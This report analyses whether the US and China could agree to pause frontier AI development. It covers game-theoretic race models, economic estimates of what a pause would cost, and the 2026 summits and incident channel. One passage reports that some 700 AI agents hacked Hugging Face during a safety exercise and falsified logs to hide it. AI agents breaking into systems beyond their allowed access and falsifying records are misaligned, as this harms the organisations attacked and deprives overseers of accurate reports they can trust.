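- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to a country and its rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*. (This differs from the *W* in the LessWrong model, which stood for the whole prize.)
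- The cost of catastrophe, *C*, is measured against a safe win, so a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both countries.
- The uncertainty, *σ*, determines how often the weaker country wins.

Each country chooses once, either to pause or to race. A win after pausing is always safe, but a win after racing causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)). Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a country's odds of winning by exp(0.15/*σ*). When *σ* is 0.1, that factor is about 4.5, which raises a country's chance of beating an equal rival from 50 to 82 per cent.

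If its rival is pausing, a country therefore weighs the extra chance of winning, worth *W* per unit of probability, against a 15 per cent chance of turning its victory into a catastrophe, a loss of 1 + *C*. If its rival is racing, pausing also leaves the country more exposed to the rival's mistakes. Solving for *C* gives each country two thresholds.

| | Pauses if the rival pauses, when *C* exceeds | Pauses even if the rival races, when *C* exceeds |
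|---|---|---|
| Leader | (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | (0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1 |
| Follower | (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *P* − 1 | (0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *P* − 1 |

The two rows differ only in the country's chance of losing when both countries make the same choice. If a country is likely to lose a fair contest, a larger share of the victories it could win by racing are ones it would otherwise miss, so a catastrophe has to be worse before the country will stop racing.

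Four outcomes are possible. Both countries pause if a catastrophe would be harmful enough, and both race if it would do little harm. If the harm falls in between, countries that are equal or nearly equal may be in a stag hunt, where a pause depends on trust. If the gap between the countries is wider, the leader may pause while the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

They say that Armstrong's model lacks the last two outcomes partly because their model allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. That reason is doubtful, because rescaling their payoffs to run from 0 for disaster to 1 for victory gives Armstrong's payoffs with an enmity of *W*/(1 + *C*). A worse catastrophe therefore has the same effect as lower enmity, and Armstrong's model already covered both. The new outcomes probably result more from limiting each country to pausing or racing, which prevents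 it from responding to a rival by taking slightly fewer precautions.

### The same danger for equals and unequals

The figures here are this report's calculations from the paper's formulas, with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. In the unequal pair the gap is 0.2, so the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

| | Pauses if the rival pauses, when *C* exceeds | Pauses whatever the rival does, when *C* exceeds |
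|---|---|---|
| Each of two equals | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader | −0.38 | 1.35 |
| Follower | 3.56 | 16.38 |

The leader's first threshold is negative because the leader will probably win anyway, and racing would only put that victory at risk. It would prefer that both countries pause even if a catastrophe were no worse for it than defeat.

If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 2), two equally matched countries are in a stag hunt and can settle on a pause, but an unequal pair cannot. The table gives the expected payoffs, with the leader's first.

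| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Whatever the other country does, the leader does better by pausing and the follower by racing, so the only equilibrium has a pausing leader and a racing follower. Racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, and creates a risk of catastrophe of almost 6 per cent that neither country would otherwise face. Better inspection would not change the follower's choice, because the follower already assumes that the leader has paused.

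A lead can also make a pause more secure. Once *C* exceeds 3.56, the leader already prefers to pause whatever the follower does, and the follower prefers to pause if the leader does, so both stop without needing to trust each other. Two equals would still depend on trust until *C* reached 8.86. When *C* is 5, for example, a joint pause is the only equilibrium for the unequal pair, while the equal pair might still race. Inequality therefore makes a pause easier to keep when the perceived danger is severe, although it makes one harder to reach when the danger is moderate.

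### Do followers really gamble?

A country that is behind will gamble on a risky technology only if it is close enough to the leader to make that worthwhile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. In the model, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable follower that is a bitter rival of the leader cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if that follower catches up.

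In Roussel and colleagues' model, unlike the other, a follower at *C* = 2 races however far behind it is, but its gain from racing shrinks quickly as the gap widens. If the leader has paused, the follower gains 0.09 by racing with a gap of 0.2, and less than 0.01 with a gap of 0.5. The only drawback to racing in their model is the added risk, so even a modest bill for chips and electricity would be enough to make a distant follower give up. In both models, the dangerous follower is a capable one that is close enough to catch up, and most estimates of the gap put China in that position.

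*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds some evidence from people. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback on winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Across 338 participants, those who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often.

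That finding is tentative. It came from an exploratory analysis, run after the data had failed to support the hypotheses registered in advance, and only one of the two fullest versions of that analysis found a significant main effect of race position. The participants also risked their own winnings and could not harm their opponents. There was stronger evidence that people became more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it, as players in a stag hunt would once they lost trust. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. This is awkward for the case for a pause, because it suggests that greater danger may not produce greater restraint, even when the player taking the risk bears all of it.

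### How far to trust the thresholds

The main weakness of Roussel and colleagues' model is that its "pause" is closer to a perfectly careful race than to a halt. When both countries pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence, without any risk. The leader in the example expects a payoff of 0.88 from pausing because it will probably win the prize anyway.

Suppose instead that a pausing country really stands still, and that a joint halt is worth 0.5 to each country, midway between victory and defeat. A country that breaks the halt then wins unopposed, whether it started ahead or behind, and its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15*C*. At *C* = 2 that is 0.55, so either country would break the halt, and the agreement becomes stable only when *C* exceeds 2.33. The published model therefore overstates the appeal of pausing for equals, whose threshold was 1.59, and overstates it far more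 for the leader. It understates the appeal for the follower, because a real halt would spare the follower a race that it would probably lose. This simple version ignores how long a follower would need to catch a leader that had stopped, which strongly affects whether the leader could respond in time.

The results also depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The gap of 0.2 does not correspond to any particular number of months. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one country always succeeds, so raising *σ* only makes the two countries' chances more equal. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the follower's first threshold from 3.56 to 1.57, and at *C* = 2 both countries then pause.

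The 15 per cent risk from racing is also a choice, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In those surveys, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while the median estimate for extinction was often near 5 per cent. These estimates concern AI in general and don't separate the risk of racing from the risk of going slowly. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, the follower would need *C* to exceed 5.93 before joining a pause. At 30 per cent, the threshold would be 1.79. The model also uses this risk to set how much speed a racer gains by neglecting safety, although a country might neglect safety and gain little speed.

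The players also can't learn or retaliate, because the game is played only once. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, pausing would stay rational only until getting ahead of the rival brought more benefit than further safety work.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The four threshold formulas follow from the stated payoffs, so the affiliation is a reason to examine the assumptions rather than the algebra. The paper defines a pause in the way that most favours its conclusion. But it does not claim that the conditions for a pause already hold, and *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, grants that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain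 from racing. The model is most useful for showing which changes would move a follower toward or away from a pause.

### What might persuade a follower to stop?

In the example with *C* = 2, the leader would gain 0.37 if the follower paused as well, and the follower would lose only 0.09. If the two countries' payoffs can be compared, the leader could compensate the follower for several times its loss and still gain. The difficulty is finding a form of compensation that the follower can rely on.

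Money is a poor incentive for the follower to stop racing. Stafford and Trager (2022) point out in *The IAEA Solution* that a leader has no reason to keep paying once it is so far ahead that the follower can no longer threaten to race. A follower that foresees this will refuse the deal, and one that is paid in full in advance can keep the money and continue racing. They propose that the leader instead share technology in return for the follower giving up the most dangerous research. The shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

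When the stakes are high, this bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, because a follower that is too close would rather try to win and a leader that is too far ahead has no need to share. The bargain also restrains only the follower, which accepts second place while the leader continues towards the transformative system. In a joint pause, the leader would have fewer new discoveries to offer, although it could still share existing models, medical applications and safety research.

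At *C* = 2, sharing enough to close the gap would lower the follower's first threshold from 3.56 to 1.59, so the follower could accept a pause. But the leader, which would otherwise pause whatever its rival did, would then pause only if it trusted its rival to do the same. A leader might reasonably prefer to share the benefits of AI but not the means of building more powerful systems.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, go much further. They want the two governments to merge leading companies into one jointly funded laboratory, share its models and divide the compute for running them roughly equally. Neither country could then use AI to dominate the other, because both would have the best models. The laboratory would have to remain the best in the world to discourage secret rival projects. They offer this as an alternative to a halt, which they reject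 because it would sacrifice too much economic and scientific progress. The two countries could also agree to set up such a laboratory after a pause. The country that is behind has less reason to break a pause if it expects an equal share of whatever comes next.

In the model, that expectation lowers the winner's advantage, *W*. With *C* at 2, the follower joins the pause once *W* falls below about 0.66, so a safe victory by its rival has to be worth at least a third as much to it as its own. But a promise to share the prize is hardest to enforce once one country has won, because a country that controls superintelligence may no longer need its rival's goodwill. Joint ownership from the start would help, as would dividing the compute before anyone has won.

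The winner's advantage also depends on what leaders believe, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors, so the two papers are not entirely independent. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. If they are right, American predictions that the winner will hold a decisive military advantage are counterproductive. Such predictions may win support for the race in Washington, but they also give Beijing reason to believe that coming second would be intolerable, which is the belief most likely to keep a follower racing.

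## What would a pause cost in money, and who would pay?

In most of the models above, a pause has no downside except delaying the prize. In practice it would also delay economic growth and perhaps medical progress, and the people who bear those losses may not be the ones who gain most from avoiding a catastrophe. Economists' estimates of this tradeoff differ widely, mainly because they disagree about whether AI will bring only more goods or also longer lives.

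### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. He starts from the value Americans place on survival, which is about $250,000 for a year of life, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

In his simplest model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by a share *g* and carries a chance *δ* of extinction. Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. Society should keep going as long as

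*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

With *v* at 6 and growth of 10 per cent, a yearly risk of 1 per cent is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the gain from growth, so the AI is worth running. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the loss rises to 12 per cent, which exceeds the gain, and society should switch the AI off at once.

People who grow richer have more to lose and less need of extra goods, so *v* rises with consumption. How fast depends on a number economists call *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent and *γ* is 1, society runs the AI for 40 years. By then consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction has reached one third. If *γ* is 2, society stops after four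 and a half years, at an accumulated risk of 4 per cent.

Jones also models a single gamble, taken at the start, as an alternative to ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

| *γ* | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
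| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited consumption adds little in the lower rows because well-being there has a ceiling that rich people are already near, whereas extra years of life have no such ceiling. Growth alone therefore justifies only a small risk unless *γ* is close to 1, while the hope of living twice as long justifies a very large one. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though he notes that many would disagree. All these figures would be lower for anyone who thinks extinction is worse.

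The thresholds compare using AI now with never using it, but a pause only postpones it. The same formulas can be used to assess a delay. With a *γ* of 2 and a 4 per cent risk, waiting one year while growth continues at 2 per cent is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.12 percentage points, or by 0.58 points if AI would also have halved the death rate. A society that would accept the risk rather than give up AI for good may therefore still do better by waiting. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to ask how long a pause should last, but the results first published contained a coding error. In the corrected version, released in August 2025, some pause is optimal for certain settings.

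### Waiting in order to learn

Delaying a technology is more valuable if the delay shows how dangerous the technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues that society should adopt a risky general-purpose technology gradually. If the potential damage is large and increases with the technology's power, society should adopt the technology more slowly when it promises faster growth.

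In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new one may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. The worked example assumes a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using it could not then switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 per cent, and the formula has only 3 to 5 per cent of sectors using it. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the old one.

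Faster growth slows adoption, partly because a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Also, if future output grows almost as fast as society discounts it, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so losing a few years at the start hardly matters. But if the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth speeds up adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model is better evidence for releasing AI slowly than for ceasing to build it. They assume, for simplicity, that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. But if nobody builds a more capable system, a year without accidents is little evidence of how that system would behave. During a halt, society would have to learn from safety research what it learns from experience in the model.

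A country that adopts AI more slowly might come out ahead. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, argues that a nation's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that reaches advanced AI later could therefore overtake the first to get there if it limits that harm better. The paper's scenarios are hypothetical and mostly involve damage well short of a national catastrophe, so its argument supports careful use whether or not anyone fears extinction.

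### What is one percentage point of risk worth?

American safety agencies put a value on preventing a death when they decide whether a rule is worth its cost. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation use figures of about $10 million or more (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*). At $10 million, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or about $34 trillion across roughly 340 million Americans.

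| | Per person | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one percentage point of extinction risk | $100,000 | $34 trillion |
| One year's output | $85,000 | $29 trillion |

One percentage point is therefore worth more than everything the country produces in a year, and each further million dollars in the official value adds $10,000 per person. The sum counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending against catastrophes, without appealing to future generations. The extrapolation to large risks is the weak point, because agencies normally apply these values to very small risks and nobody can pay more than they own to avoid a large one.

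By this calculation, giving up 1 per cent of output for a year, or $850 a person, is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in 12,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

He then calculates how much a country should spend on making AI safer, but this part of the March 2025 draft is less convincing. Its baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk, half of which money could remove, and the best amount to spend is then 15.8 per cent of output every year for a decade. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the average is 8.1 per cent, though in a third of them the best amount is zero. The model appears to count ten years of spending as if it were one. The baseline programme would cost more than one and a half years' output and lower the risk from 1 per cent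 to 0.67 per cent. The draft puts the value of removing half a percentage point at 60 per cent of one year's output, so removing a third of a point would be worth only about 40 per cent. With the full cost included, the best amount in the baseline would be zero, because the model assumes that money does so little to reduce the risk. This problem doesn't affect the $100,000 calculation, which doesn't depend on that model.

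The cost of a pause would be mostly lost growth. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a forecast that AI and other automation will add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth until 2040. Suppose a five-year pause removed all of that, and the economy then stayed as far behind its former path for another 20 years. Ignoring compounding and discounting, the bill would look like this:

| Growth lost in each year of the pause | Total loss, in years of output | Fall in extinction risk that would justify it |
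|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 0.7 | 0.6 points |
| 3.6 points | 4.1 | 3.5 points |

Most of the loss comes after the pause, during the years spent catching up. Both rows probably overstate the loss, since people would go on using existing AI and finding new uses for it. To justify the larger cost, research during the pause would have to reduce the danger by 3.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent and expects five years of research to halve it should accept even that cost, because the danger would fall by 5 points. Someone who puts the danger at 1 per cent could accept the smaller cost if the research removed most of the danger, but could never accept the larger one.

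China has more to gain from growth. Jones points out that poorer people should accept more risk for higher living standards because extra consumption matters more to them. With a *γ* of 2, people in a country with half the consumption per person of the United States and the same preferences should accept a risk of up to 10 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth, while Americans should accept up to 4.9 per cent. Chinese consumption per person is lower still, so on growth alone China has a weaker economic reason to pause. The difference shrinks if AI also halves the death rate, when the thresholds become 33 per cent for the poorer country and 29 per cent for the United States.

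### The lives lost to delay

Medical progress is the stronger part of the case for speed. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a controllable superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. His analysis considers only the interests of people alive now.

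In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With it, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If surviving its launch added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would be 33 per cent.

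The 97 per cent figure has little bearing on a pause, because it comes from a comparison with never building superintelligence. Most people also don't simply want the highest life expectancy. Bostrom himself observes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

His timing models are more relevant. In these, safety research lowers the risk each year while people continue to die of other causes. Unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. Safety progress favours an early launch if it is very fast, because little waiting is needed, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, and expecting a much better life after launch shortens it.

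The central trade-off fits in one line. Let *m* be the share of people who die in a year, and suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the aim is to get as many living people as possible safely to the other side, another year's wait is worthwhile while the risk exceeds

*m* / (0.1 + 0.9*m*)

Bostrom's models use a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which puts the limit at about 20 per cent. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population (170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year), which lowers the limit to 7 per cent. The models overstate deaths during a short pause roughly threefold because they give everybody the same chance of dying, whereas most living people are young and unlikely to die soon. The error shrinks over longer delays, as today's population ages.

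Other critics object to the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not defend considering only people now alive as the correct standpoint overall, but that it could form part of a more plausible view. His reply is reasonable, because governments do care mostly about people who are already alive. Defenders of a pause can also answer him without invoking future generations, since on actual death rates waiting benefits people now alive even if the risk is well below what many of those defenders fear.

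A harder objection is that a pause could come too early. Bostrom would often move quickly to AGI and then stop for months or a few years before deploying it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn fastest once they had the real system to study, so the same time spent paused earlier would improve safety less. A single decision-maker might well follow this advice, but two rivals would find it harder because restraint is most fragile when AGI is close, as the RAND model of repeated choices showed. They may have to stop earlier than is ideal for research, while they can still agree to. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

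Fewer people might die during a pause if it covered only general-purpose frontier systems, because specialised medical AI could keep improving. If death rates fell, people could wait longer for superintelligence with less risk of dying first. In one of Bostrom's examples, a 90 per cent fall in age-related decline within five years might justify launching superintelligence in 50 years, since most people alive now could still expect to be alive then.

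### What would a pause strand?

Companies would keep earning money from the AI they already sell, but would lose the return on what they had spent developing its successors. Much of the equipment used for development can also serve customers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading laboratory devotes half of its compute to research on more capable systems, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers. A pause would then free enough capacity to double the service to customers or expand safety research roughly tenfold. These shares are scenario assumptions, not figures from company accounts. Prices would probably fall if every laboratory tried to sell its spare capacity at once.

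Existing systems do seem to have room to spread. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies already using AI. Almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. Only one in five had mature arrangements for governing them. A few years without new models would give the others time to catch up.

The real losses would fall on investments that pay off only if AI becomes more capable. Share prices reflect profits that investors expect from systems nobody has built yet, and some data centres under construction would have no training runs to host. Chipmakers would suffer if their customers stopped expanding, and so would young companies that have few customers and large research budgets. Established companies would be better placed. They would save the cost of developing each new model, a saving that Gan counts among the gains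 from a joint pause, but they might have to compete harder on price.

These losses are modest for a whole country, though they can ruin a company. Writing off $1 trillion of AI investment would cost about $2,900 per American. At the official value of life, a fall in extinction risk of 0.03 percentage points would justify that cost. In China, the $53 billion behind Alibaba's superintelligence roadmap is roughly 0.3 per cent of a year's national output, and Alibaba could still use much of the equipment to serve customers.

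Governments could reduce companies' losses by buying their idle compute for safety research, which would shift part of the cost from shareholders to taxpayers. Jones instead raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund that research, so that the industry pays. Companies would be less likely to resist a pause if they were compensated, but a tax would be easier to defend to voters who never owned shares in them.

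### Who gains when the country loses?

A company has less reason than its country to avoid a catastrophe because it bears only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. In their numerical example, a company bears the square root of the damage to society, so if society loses four times a sector's output, the company loses twice that output. By their formulas, the market would then finish adopting the technology roughly 12 to 18 years too early.

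The break-even formula from the LessWrong model gives a similar result for building AI. A company that could at most double its value or lose all of it would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 10 per cent for the country in the running example. Its owners would die in an extinction like everyone else, but the company's accounts don't include that loss.

A tax equal to the harm that companies ignore would correct this in principle. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that such taxes fall short when developers disagree about the danger and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. They propose that the regulator decide whether a system can be released at once or must go through a trial, and then use the trial results to approve or withdraw it. Their reasoning favours direct limits over taxes, and a pause is a direct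 limit.

Racing does not always serve private interests, though. A company that would lose customers by stopping alone might welcome a halt that also bound its competitors, and some company leaders have said they would slow down on those terms. Incentives alone also do not show how much influence companies have over policy in Washington or Beijing.

Officials with short terms have a different reason to hesitate. Suppose a pause removes one percentage point of risk that would otherwise have been spread evenly over 20 years. An official who has four years left in office and ignores everything afterwards counts only a fifth of the benefit, or $20,000 per person. That would still exceed the $3,400 cost of giving up 1 per cent of output each year over the term. But voters would notice the lost growth and could not see the catastrophe that was prevented, so they might blame the official for the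 cost and give no credit for the benefit.

The prospect of longer life could divide leaders from the people they govern even more sharply. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner, other things being equal, because they are less likely to survive a delay. A man in his late seventies has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying within a year. If he cares only about his own survival, the formula for waiting implies that he should stop waiting once the risk of catastrophe falls to about 34 per cent, whereas the average person should wait until it falls to 7 per cent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than is rational for humanity.

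A leader who expected superintelligence to save his own life could believe in the danger and still refuse a pause that would benefit almost everyone younger than him. Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73, but neither has to reason this way, since leaders may care about their families, their country or how history will remember them. Häggström is 58 and sees the race as a threat to his chances of reaching 65.

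## Do the American and Chinese governments act as if the danger were shared?

Nobody outside a government can see how likely its leaders think an AI catastrophe is. Their sacrifices are better evidence than their public statements, which are easy to make. During 2026 Washington and Beijing began to treat AI accidents and misuse as a common problem. But neither has publicly offered to stop its companies from building more capable systems, and both still want to lead the world in AI.

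### Three summits and an incident channel

AI was a side issue when Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Trump confirmed that AI guardrails had been on the agenda, The Next Web reported. But neither government mentioned their competition over technology in its account of the talks, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

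In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked outside organisations. VOA reports that in the best-known case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Such agents could just as easily break into a Chinese ministry or an American power station, so each government now has to worry about accidents in the other's laboratories and about being blamed for accidents in its own.

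By September the two governments were discussing the problem directly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first round of AI talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China–US AI dialogue begins"). At the summit on 24 and 25 September the presidents agreed to

- establish a dialogue for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI,
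- hold its next exchange by November, and
- open a channel between the two governments for communicating about AI incidents.

*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, shows that the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry described these terms in much the same way. However, the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the ministry kept calling it AI. The American label covers AI in general, so its use doesn't mean the presidents discussed systems far beyond human ability.

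An incident channel requires nobody to pause or limit AI development, and governments would use it only after something had gone wrong. Its main value is that it could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way. A channel might help with that, but by making the race a little less dangerous, it would also make the race a little easier to justify.

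Much of the channel is still undefined. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) notes that the White House has not specified what counts as an incident. By mid-November, neither government had publicly stated who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other.

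Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI launch major operations by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in writing after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out this omission and adds that Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans. The new understanding would cover more than the old one, but neither government has explained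 how anyone would monitor it.

The exchange due by November had not taken place when the presidents met. UDN reported that officials had scheduled it for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?") still described it as forthcoming. It is unconfirmed whether the officials met on the 27th, who attended or what they decided. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

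### What Washington says and does

During Xi's September visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes him as intending to "leave it exactly where it is". Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, supported dialogue with Beijing but warned that it must not drift towards global governance.

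Trump's tone shifted in November, though not consistently. In Shenzhen he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and he called the technology "almost completely good" apart from "some bad elements". The next day in Washington he said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) connects the announcement with a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

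The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies but not to a bargain between two presidents. A verified pause could begin as such a bargain. But someone who considers AI almost completely good probably thinks the risk of catastrophe is far too low to justify a pause.

Bessent explained his objection to a pause more clearly on 8 September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a progressive American think tank. This is a claim about China's intentions and doesn't address how dangerous AI is. In the break-even model, a country that is certain its rival will build should build too, unless disaster is certain. An official could therefore make Bessent's argument and still prefer that both countries stop.

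The Center for American Progress sees this ambiguity too. Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's mind if he means what he said, but he might also find another reason to refuse. In November he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That reason doesn't rule out a joint pause either, because a halt on both sides would preserve the lead.

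Bessent's reasons for talking to Beijing are also self-interested. He told a New York audience on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. Later talks could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Washington thus treats loss of control as an emergency to manage, and Bessent has not presented it as a reason to develop AI more slowly.

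The administration has been stricter with American companies than its speeches suggest. According to the Center for American Progress, an executive order of 2 June produced an unpublished framework that is officially voluntary but works much like a licensing system. The government's export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt.

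The US government was therefore willing to hold back its own companies for a time while their Chinese competitors carried on. This is the best evidence that American officials will accept some competitive disadvantage for safety, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a pause, since a company that cannot sell a finished model can keep building the next one. The use of export controls also suggests that officials worried more about who would get the models than about losing control of them. In late September Trump signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

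Meanwhile the administration has continued to compete with China for compute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the National Security Council and the Treasury, which Bessent runs, wrote the rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

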